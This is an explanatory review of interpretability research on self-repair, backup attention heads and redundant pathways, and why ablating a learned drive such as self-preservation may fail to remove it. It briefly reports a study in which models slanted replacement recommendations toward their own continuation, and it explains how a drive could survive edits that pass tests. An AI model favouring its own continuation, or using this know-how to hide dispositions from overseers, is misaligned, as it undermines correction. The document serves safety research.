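# Self-repair and redundant pathways as obstacles to removing a learned drive by ablation

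## Ablation, learned drives, and the inference from one to the other

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network and observing what changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains neural networks' behaviour by studying their internal workings, use it to test whether a part contributes to a behaviour. If it does, the behaviour should weaken when the part is disabled. Ablation can also be used to edit a model. Someone who believes that a particular part makes a model flatter its users or resist shutdown might hope to remove that part and keep the rest. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) present this kind of control as one of the field's main promises for safety. Both uses are difficult in large language models because other parts of the network often compensate for some or all of what the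 ablation removed.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the final stream is the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers wrote. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, an ablation study from Google DeepMind, write one layer's update as

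$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z^l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m^l$ is what its MLP adds.

An attention head moves information between positions. It takes a mixture of information from the tokens so far, weighted by their relevance to the current token, and writes it into the current stream. Each layer has many heads whose outputs add together, so researchers can ablate one and leave the others in that layer intact. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position, and its units are called neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads as routers and MLPs as refining what the heads have gathered.

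After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its size. In RMSNorm, a common version, the divisor is the root mean square of the stream's entries. A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns the stream into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary, and another function converts the logits to probabilities. If the divisor were fixed, each logit would be a sum with one term per component. But removing one component's write changes the size of the stream, and so changes the divisor somewhat. This rescales everything the other components wrote.

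### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so an ablation has to replace that output with something. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed a separate average for each token position over 20,000 samples. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

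Zero ablation can be misleading because zero may not be a neutral value for the rest of the network. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) takes an example from the researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the stream whatever the input. Zeroing that head could badly damage the model even though the head carries no information about the input, because later layers were trained with the constant in place. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. Resample ablation also keeps the output within a realistic range, but it adds noise because the result depends on which other input the researcher draws. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts to average out this noise.

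The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments than in others. When *Through the Looking Glass* ablated the components that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, the three replacements gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When it kept only those components and ablated everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation and 3 percent under resampling. The 33 percent figure overstates the method's success, because zeroing the rest of the network also removes the components that were suppressing the prediction.

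Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on a single scale. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, and for a given component they recorded the midpoint $m$ of its two activations and the difference $\Delta$ between them. Overwriting the component with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

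where +1 is the intact model, 0 removes the true-or-false signal and −1 swaps in the signal of the opposite statement. Zero ablation lands wherever $2m/\Delta$ happens to fall. Mean ablation lands near 0 on average, but a pair with a small difference can receive a large dose. So two studies that both report ablating a component may have removed rather different amounts of its signal, and on some prompts may have reversed it.

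### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can help a prediction by raising the correct logit directly or by supplying something that later components use. The direct effect measures only the first contribution. It is the change in output when a researcher alters the component and holds every other component at its original value. The total effect, which a plain ablation measures, is the change in output when everything downstream can change in response.

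In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and also disrupts whatever depended on it. It was smaller partly because a later layer increased its own contribution, a response they named the Hydra effect.

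Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap into a measurement:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Self-repair is the change in the correct next token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's own direct effect. In the paper's worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, which contributes almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so the head's direct effect falls by about 0.5. If the other components and the normalisation did not change, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and a researcher who looked only at the ablation would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, two fifths of its actual direct effect.

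If the quantity were 0.5, the repair would be complete and the ablation would show no effect; above 0.5, the model would do better without the head. For a head that had been helping, a negative value means that later components also got worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage and distinguish from repair. When they ran the measurement on a million tokens of ordinary training text, many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually partial, and for a single head it varied greatly from one token to the next.

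Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair makes ablation "an unreliable tool". They also admit to being puzzled about whether a head with a high direct effect is irrelevant, or important and well backed up, when the network fully repairs its loss. The formula does not distinguish these cases. It also covers only one logit at one position, and Rushing and Nanda list as a limitation that they studied the repair of direct effects and no broader behavioural measure. Applying the formula to a disposition that unfolds over a paragraph, or over an hour of an agent's work, takes an extra step that their experiments do not provide.

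### Redundancy, self-repair and relearning

A behaviour can survive an ablation for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Passive redundancy means that several components were already doing the same job before the ablation. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and that token leads its nearest rival by 0.8. Ablating one head shrinks the lead to 0.3, but the model still outputs the same token, so someone who records only the output would see no change. Self-repair is zero by the formula, because the logit fell by exactly the head's direct effect.

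In self-repair, something downstream changes in response to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues give a toy version in which the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. The term $f$ is zero while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when an ablation sets $x$ to anything else. If the ablation sets $x$ to zero, $y$ is still $u$, but $f$ now supplies all of it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that single ablations then understate the contributions of both the first component and its backup, because the backup compensates when the first is ablated and is inactive while the first is intact. The missing amount appears only as an interaction, when researchers ablate the two together.

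The line between the two is less sharp than it looks in the toy model. Ahmad and colleagues varied the ablation dose gradually and found that downstream units responded roughly linearly, with no threshold at which they switched on. They explain this by saying that the opposing or supporting connection already exists in the intact model and ablation only releases it. They tested this mainly on true-or-false judgements, so it may not hold in every case. The downstream change is real whether or not their explanation is right.

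Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network, without changing the weights, and stops when the researcher reverses the ablation. Relearning requires further training, which changes the weights until the model can produce the behaviour again, perhaps through a different pathway. A model that shows no self-repair could still relearn the behaviour.

### What counts as a learned drive

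Nearly all the work on self-repair concerns facts and small skills. In a typical experiment, McGrath and colleagues ask a model which sport Honus Wagner played and measure the logit of one token. A learned drive is a broader internal mechanism, acquired in training, that pushes behaviour toward some outcome across many situations. A drive toward self-preservation, if a model had one, might produce a slanted recommendation in one conversation and an extra line of code in another, and the two outputs might share almost no tokens. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. It defines behaviour as what the model does on an input, an intention as the model's objective in a particular episode, and a drive as a relatively stable disposition behind both.

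The definition requires only something researchers can test, not feelings or awareness. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, show what such a test might involve. They count an internal state as a goal if it appears before the action (pre-commitment), allows different means in different settings (plasticity) and lasts while the action is under way (persistence). They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, and found a state that meets these conditions in the outputs of 122 attention heads. It meets the persistence condition only with a qualification, because the model appears to recompute the sub-goal repeatedly by rereading the prompt instead of carrying one state forward. When they copied the state from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually went on to write the same operation in C++.

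These sub-goals are not yet drives, because they come from the prompt and a new prompt replaces them, whereas a drive would come from the weights. This matters for ablation because a researcher can block a model's access to a sentence in the prompt, but a trained disposition may have no such sentence to block.

Researchers dispute whether current models have drives in any stronger sense. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes so consistently that a ranking fitted to some of their choices predicted the rest with 94 percent accuracy on average. The companion post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that the researchers also offered those outcomes as prizes, telling a model, for example, that a sponsor would save sixty giant pandas if its essay won a competition. No model wrote reliably better on any of four writing tasks when the prize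 was an outcome it had ranked highly, although telling the models to try harder did improve their work. The researchers take this as a reason to presume that models lack desires until someone shows otherwise.

Other evidence supports the opposite view. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees the same performance figures in two roles, once as the deployed system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. Recommendations reversed with the role, especially when the two systems differed by less than 2 percent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a third reading in its persona selection model, on which a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the system does. On this reading, a tendency toward self-preservation would presumably depend on the parts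 of the network that sustain the character, which may be much of the network.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons, which bears directly on ablation, is that several different algorithms may implement the same goal even within one system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that read the weights could not tell which task a network had learned. Those networks were linear toy models, and the result of Sen Sharma and colleagues suggests that a large model's goals can leave a readable trace. But if several algorithms may also implement the same drive, a researcher who finds one of them has not necessarily found the drive.

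### The two inferences

The first inference is that a component matters little because ablating it changed little. This treats the total effect of the ablation as the component's contribution, which can be wrong, as the head with a direct effect of 0.5 shows. Sen Sharma and colleagues provide an example much closer to goals. They blinded their 122 heads to the task by restricting each one's attention to the first token of the text. The model went on implementing the next sub-goal almost as well as before. When they blinded a broader set of 250 heads, performance dropped sharply. In the reverse experiment, the 122 heads kept their view of the upcoming sub-goal while the other heads from layer 20 upward lost theirs, and the model largely succeeded. The 122 heads were therefore sufficient for the task, although the first experiment alone would have suggested that they didn't matter. Sen Sharma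 and colleagues attribute the model's success without them to redundant pathways through other heads, but a success rate alone cannot show whether those heads did more than usual or had been doing enough all along.

The second inference is that if ablation stopped the behaviour in our tests, the drive is gone. This is doubtful because a drive acts across many situations and a test set samples only a few of them. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was strong on some tokens and absent on others for the same head, so a second pathway could be inactive on every test prompt and still produce the behaviour elsewhere. Their next-token measurements don't show that this happens with an actual drive, but they don't rule it out. *From personas to intentions* notes that training can likewise leave a model passing its behavioural tests with its underlying motivations unchanged.

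The second inference can also fail because an ablation can stop a behaviour by damaging the skills that the behaviour needs. For example, a model that can no longer put together a coherent argument will not argue against its own replacement, so the ablation would look successful on a test for self-preservation. To distinguish this kind of damage from removal of the drive, researchers have to check what else the ablation broke, and whether the behaviour returns once the skill does.

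## Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Before anyone measured self-repair, researchers knew that a transformer can lose many of its attention heads without much harm. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this finding to 2019, when Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, one at a time and found that zeroing a head usually made little difference. Most heads may have done little, or several may have done the same job, and neither explanation requires the remaining heads to change. The first clear sign that they do change came in 2022, from an ablation of three heads that clearly contributed a lot.

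### The name movers in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, predicts the missing name at the end of a short sentence about two people. In a typical prompt, Mary and John have gone to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the correct answer is Mary. They call the task indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of the last clause. They built the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

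The circuit has 26 heads and works in roughly three steps. Some early heads detect that John appears twice. A second group, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John), carries that information to the end of the sentence and steers later heads away from John. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers by their direct effects. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with the one it would have made on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and held the other heads fixed. Replacing the contribution of any of the three name movers lowered the margin substantially. These heads also copied names in general. When they attended to a name, they placed it among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less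 than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the score of whatever name they attended to.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages, to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The margin fell by only 5 percent, although the ablation should have ruined performance on the task. When they measured direct effects again in the ablated model, heads that had contributed slightly before had become the main contributors. They set a threshold, kept the eight heads above it that did not already belong to another group, and named them backup name movers.

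The name "backup heads" suggests a more uniform group than the researchers found. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to John, the wrong name. The researchers acknowledge that their threshold was arbitrary. Rushing and Nanda later observed that the backup heads sometimes move names in more general text too, so "backup" describes their role in this task better than their behavior in general.

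Measuring the intact model's performance would not have revealed the backup heads, because a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads reproduced the full model's margin to within 0.1. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one. A researcher could find one circuit and reproduce the model's behaviour without knowing about the other. Their own 26-head circuit was still incomplete after they added the backup heads. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and the largest gap they found between the two margins was 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin. Most of the sets that produced the largest gaps mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

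### Where the margin came back from

In 2026, Gong and colleagues repeated the name-mover experiment using zero ablation, one template and four samples of 96 prompts. The margin fell 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also recorded each head group's direct contribution to the margin before and after ablation.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
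| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

If nothing else had changed, the margin would have dropped to about 0.05. The remaining heads made up about 2.28 of the missing 2.52, and the eight backups supplied slightly less than half of that. The rest came from the other 133 heads, whose combined contribution went from opposing the correct name to slightly favouring it. Wang and colleagues had already seen part of this: the negative name movers opposed the answer less after the ablation, and one of them began to support it. Ahmad and colleagues applied their dose measurements to the same task, and all seven heads that fitted the pattern they were testing were of this opposing kind. The usual account, in which idle backups take over, therefore explains only about half of the recovery in its best-known example, and those backups were already contributing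 0.57 before the ablation.

To test whether the backups' larger contribution helps preserve the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond, which confirms that some of the surviving margin depends on the backups changing. This extra drop is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had grown, possibly because other heads respond to the freezing.

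The change is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output a quarter at a time, the backups' output grew by about 4 percentage points at each step and ended 15 percent larger, while the output of randomly chosen heads hardly changed. The response also seems specific to the name movers. A ranking of heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were ablated put the documented backups near the top. When the researchers instead ablated other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the same ranking did worse than chance at finding the backups, which a general disturbance of the network would not explain.

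With the name movers intact, ablating the eight backups reduced the margin by only 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads together reduced it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 total from ablating each head separately. About half of the margin was still left, and accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing between the two names. Ablating every documented name mover and backup did not remove the skill, even though it is very narrow, the model is small, and researchers have studied the circuit closely for years.

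### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so would favour models that can work with parts missing. They also wondered whether the effect existed outside their one task. McGrath and colleagues answered both questions in 2023 by showing that DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, also compensated for missing parts on prompts about facts.

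They used 1,209 such prompts, all of which the model could complete correctly. For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer in turn and recorded the change in the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. Separately, they computed each layer's direct effect by passing its output alone through the unembedding, with the normalisation divisor held fixed. Both are reasonable measures of a layer's importance, but they were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

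To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer and recomputed the direct effect of each layer after it. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some of the later MLP layers, which had lowered the answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

For the full set of prompts, they added up all the downstream changes that followed the ablation of an attention layer $k$:

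$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l>k} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l\geq k} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l)$$

Here CE is the compensatory effect, and each $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the direct effect of one attention layer $a^l$ or MLP layer $m^l$. The second sum starts at $k$ itself because each layer's MLP comes after its attention heads. They then fitted a line to predict this total from the ablated layer's direct effect.

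The slope of the fit is the share of the lost logit that was restored. It was below one for every layer past layer 13, so the repair was incomplete. Repair was strongest at the middle layers, where downstream changes restored about 70 percent of the loss. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 1 logit appears to contribute only 0.3 when ablated. The variance explained measures how well the size of the loss predicted the size of the compensation across prompts. It peaked at 92 percent at layer 23 of 32, where the loss nearly determined the compensation. This does not mean that 92 percent of the loss was restored.

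The 92 percent figure also mostly reflects changes in MLP layers, not one attention layer taking over from another, which is what the name "Hydra effect" suggests. When an early layer was ablated, changes in later attention layers made up a considerable part of the response. By layer 22 more of the response came from MLPs, and at layer 23, where compensation was most regular, almost all of it came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less.

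These experiments treat a whole attention layer as one component, so they cannot identify which heads respond. They also don't show whether layer 20 made up only for layer 18's direct effect on the answer or also supplied information that later layers would have taken from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues note that deciding between these possibilities would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once. The second would be more troublesome for a learned drive, because the substitute would then supply information to everything that depended on the original.

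### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating an entire attention layer is a drastic intervention, and questions about facts are a narrow sample of what a model does. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters, using text from The Pile, the large general collection on which the Pythia models were trained. Because a head tends to matter on only a few tokens, they studied the 2 percent of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. Repair in the later layers was much stronger for some heads than for others. Because the averages cover only these selected tokens, they do not show how much repair occurs in text in general.

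Much of the regularity in the Chinchilla results disappeared at the level of single heads. Rushing and Nanda write that a rule such as "late heads recover 70 percent of their direct effect" fails immediately on their data. Single heads did not behave more cleanly than whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the earlier results were messy because whole layers were ablated.

Rushing and Nanda looked most closely at four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, each over 5,000 tokens. Two of these heads showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens, from almost none to more than the head had been contributing. When the repair exceeded the head's contribution, the logit of the correct token went up after they removed a head that had been raising it. Another head, in layer 20, often had a substantial direct effect, but the change in the logit after ablation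 was not clearly related to that effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the network may repair the loss of some heads almost completely.

They also found it very hard to give a single percentage for how much of a head's loss a model makes up, because the head's direct effect is often close to zero and dividing by it produces enormous values that dominate any average. Still, the first example, the name task, looks like a strong case of repair. There the network made up roughly nine tenths of the name movers' direct contribution, compared with about 70 percent in Chinchilla's middle layers and anywhere from none to more than all of the loss for single heads on ordinary text. The models and methods differ too much for a proper comparison, but the figures fit Rushing and Nanda's suspicion that complete repair may be a feature of certain narrow sets of prompts.

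The variation is arguably a bigger problem for someone trying to remove a behaviour than a steady 70 percent would be, because a researcher could correct for a constant rate.

### Heads that seem to go unrepaired

Rushing and Nanda mention two common kinds of head whose loss the network does not seem to make up for, though their evidence is anecdotal and they give no figures. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. An induction head uses that information to continue repeated sequences, so if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the score of B. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these jobs may be so basic that a model has particular heads dedicated to them.

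The 2026 replication of the name task by Gong and colleagues gives this some numerical support. Ablating the circuit's induction heads reduced the 2.57 margin by 1.34, and ablating its S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.31. Both groups help work out which name to avoid. Ablating the name movers, which write the answer, reduced the margin by only 0.28.

The network may still have responded. In this circuit, the induction and S-inhibition heads work by passing information to later heads, so their direct effect is the wrong baseline, and the usual formula for self-repair cannot show whether the damage would have been greater without a response. The same problem came up in Chinchilla, where ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect to replace. Nearly all of this work measures how a network compensates for the loss of components that contribute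 directly to an answer. A learned drive would presumably sit further upstream and influence many different answers through later components, so these measurements would be much less useful for studying it.

The upstream heads are better targets for an edit on the name task, where ablating them did nearly five times as much damage to the behaviour. But induction heads continue repeated patterns of every kind, so removing them would damage much more than the choice between Mary and John.

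### Newer models

Later studies have found similar responses in more models, although they do not always separate self-repair from ordinary redundancy. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of why compression harms larger language models more, compares a model's measured output after ablation with the output calculated as if the rest of the network did not respond. The difference between the two is the repair, and it appeared in Pythia, Meta's OPT and Llama. The experiments removed different amounts from each model, so they cannot show which model repairs more.

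The study also removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As the surviving retrieval heads contributed less, the backup response grew. The heads that suppress copying, much as the negative name movers do, opposed the answer less and less, and by the tenth removal they had almost stopped opposing it. That part of the compensation presumably has a limit, since there was hardly any suppression left to release. The backup response showed no sign of running out over the ten removals, so someone who ablates heads in sequence and sees the behaviour persist cannot assume that the next removal will eliminate it.

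Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the largest being the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The models had to continue repeated sequences of random tokens, a task that relies on induction heads. The researchers ablated each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten other heads that their method had picked out. In all eight models, this did more damage than ablating the same four with ten random heads, ranging from 1.9 times as much in the smallest Pythia model to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

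This need not contradict the anecdote about induction heads going unrepaired, because the ten extra heads may have been sharing the work all along. In three of the eight models, ablating the next ten strongest induction heads did more damage than ablating the ten that the method chose. The result shows that these newer models have further heads capable of the task, but not how much those heads change when the first four are gone. An editor who ablated only the four strongest heads would have missed the others whether or not they change.

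## What produces the compensation

When a component's output disappears from a transformer, several effects can look like repair. The final normalisation rescales whatever is left. Later components that were cancelling the missing output have less to cancel. A later head may do the missing head's job. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair comes mostly from fixed connections that also operate in the intact model. Researchers have quantified some of these mechanisms as percentages, but the percentages have different denominators and can't be added together.

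### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The simplest mechanism is normalisation. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the normalisation divisor shrinks too, so everything left in the stream is scaled up, even if no head or neuron changes.

Rushing and Nanda derived the effect for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run side by side, so that only the normalisation comes after the head. Let $r$ be the final stream, $S$ its divisor and $u$ the unembedding vector for the correct token. The token's logit is $r \cdot u / S$. The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$ and the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, so the new logit is

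$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r\cdot u}{S}\right) + \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{\Delta H\cdot u}{S}\right)$$

The first bracket is the old logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

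Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 to that logit, and the divisor falls by about 2 percent, so $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which makes the self-repair 0.19.

The size of this repair depends mostly on how strongly the other components support the token, and very little on how much the head contributed. If the head had supplied only 0.1, the same rescaling would still have raised the logit by about 0.1 after the ablation. This is one way to get the overcorrection that Rushing and Nanda saw on some tokens. In this simple case the rescaling multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it can't return a token to first place once another token's logit has passed it. It does preserve some of the model's confidence, which looks like repair when only one logit is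 measured.

Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, and a replacement output from an unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor fell on 91 percent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the divisor fixed while ablating.

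Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They divided the normalisation repair on each token by the head's direct effect, set negative values to zero and values above 100 percent to 100, and averaged the results. Without these limits, a few very large ratios would have dominated the average. But the limits also mean that the figure could partly reflect how often the repair exceeds the direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists. In places they call it 30 percent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a network restores half of a head's direct effect, 30 percent of the direct effect is 60 percent of the self-repair.

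Ahmad and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. In their experiments on true-or-false judgements, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in a downstream unit's contribution, and in half of the comparisons its effect was in the wrong direction. Rescaling also could not explain their main result, in which units' contributions to the correct answer changed from negative to positive, because multiplying by a positive factor does not change a contribution's sign.

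The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's signal in this test instead of deleting it. The replacement was the signal for the opposite answer, sometimes amplified, and in two of the three models they checked, the stream often grew as a result. They say that deletion does shrink the stream and that their check does not apply to deletion. The rough 30 percent figure is therefore still the relevant one for ordinary ablation.

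### Release of erasure

In Chinchilla's later layers, most of the compensation came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds to it by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the other $0.7x$ is counted as self-repair. This requires the later component to respond to the earlier one. If both respond separately to something further upstream, the subtraction remains after the ablation and there is no repair.

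Nothing takes over the early component's job in this example. Suppose $x$ is 1 and the rest of the network supplies 2 logits both before and after the ablation. The ablation lowers the logit from 2.3 to 2. The direct effect of 1 therefore overstates what the early component was adding to the output, and the drop of 0.3 is the better measure. McGrath and colleagues make a similar point with the toy model $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, the output is always zero, so setting $x$ to zero changes nothing. It also changes nothing in their self-repair version, but there it's because $f$ replaces what was lost. A null result from ablation therefore doesn't show whether another route replaced the signal or the signal never reached the output.

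The distinction matters when editing a model. If later components were cancelling most of what a target wrote, removing the target has little effect but also leaves little behind. Removing the later components by mistake would be worse, because it would leave the full $x$ uncancelled.

Within an MLP layer, relatively few neurons do most of this cancelling on any one token. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and found that the neuron that repaired the most on each token usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole usually supported the correct token. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron compensated for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases.

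However, the neurons that do the repair change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons in the final layer also shifted slightly, and these shifts largely cancelled out. Someone editing the model therefore could not remove this kind of repair by ablating a handful of neurons identified on one set of prompts.

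Attention heads can also erase, and their mechanism is clearer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the stronger of the two negative name movers from the name task. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once often reappear. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely. Disabling everything in the head except this operation preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

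Copy suppression produces self-repair almost automatically. The name movers promote "Mary", and the negative heads suppress that prediction. When an ablation silences the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, and their weaker suppression offsets part of the ablation's effect. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in every later head's contribution to the margin and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total.

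The suppressors also partly compensate for each other. Ablating the first often makes the second, in layer 11, suppress more, because the prediction now reaches it at full strength. In this case, the compensation works against the answer.

### A job left undone

Most of the repair on the name task that copy suppression does not explain comes from backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers write a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and so raise its logit less. Ablating the name movers reverses both reactions, and both reversals raise the correct name's logit.

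The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different information. McDougall and colleagues took the name movers' output, removed the part that directly raises the correct name's logit, and let only that change affect the later heads' queries. Most backup heads' contributions hardly changed, so what normally suppresses them must lie mostly in the rest of the name movers' output.

Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a rough prediction of the next token held in the residual stream, and heads in several layers can make the same refinement. Some early component writes a signal that a name is needed. The first head that can respond moves the name and probably also writes a signal that this has been done. If an ablation removes that head, the second signal is never written, so a later head responds to the first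 one and moves the name instead. Self-repair would then result from the model's normal processing and require no special mechanism for handling damage.

When the backup heads were fed the stream that the name movers read, they started moving names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, although the test is drastic because it amounts to deleting everything between them. Some heads also react to their own output. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head's output back into its input reduced its direct effect, and adding more reduced it further. That would make sense if the output included a signal that the head had already done its job. But other heads increased their effect, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation.

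*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports another experiment on retrieval heads, in which ablating them completely made the selected backup heads contribute more on average. When the researchers cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to those later heads, the backup heads' contribution barely changed or fell slightly, but copy-suppression heads became more favourable to the answer. Copy-suppression heads can apparently react directly to a head's output, while backup heads need something more, perhaps a change that passes through other components first. This result would not occur if backup heads just read a "done" mark directly from the missing head.

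The hypothesis also can't be true of everything a model does. Self-repair doesn't seem to occur for previous-token and induction heads, and circuits such as the one for the name task depend on several steps in a fixed order. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some functions may be too complicated to duplicate across layers.

It is an open question whether a learned drive would behave more like name moving or more like induction. If early layers marked an outcome as desirable and later heads acted on that mark, ablating those heads would leave the mark in place for other heads to use, so the mark would be the better target.

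### A fixed coupling

Each of these accounts came from researchers who ablated something and then looked for what changed. Ahmad and colleagues object that a single ablation isn't enough to identify the kind of response. A backup that switches on when a signal disappears can give the same before and after readings as a unit that has always responded in proportion to the signal. Telling them apart requires intermediate settings. The dose scale provides these, running from +1 for the intact model through 0 to −1 for the reversed signal.

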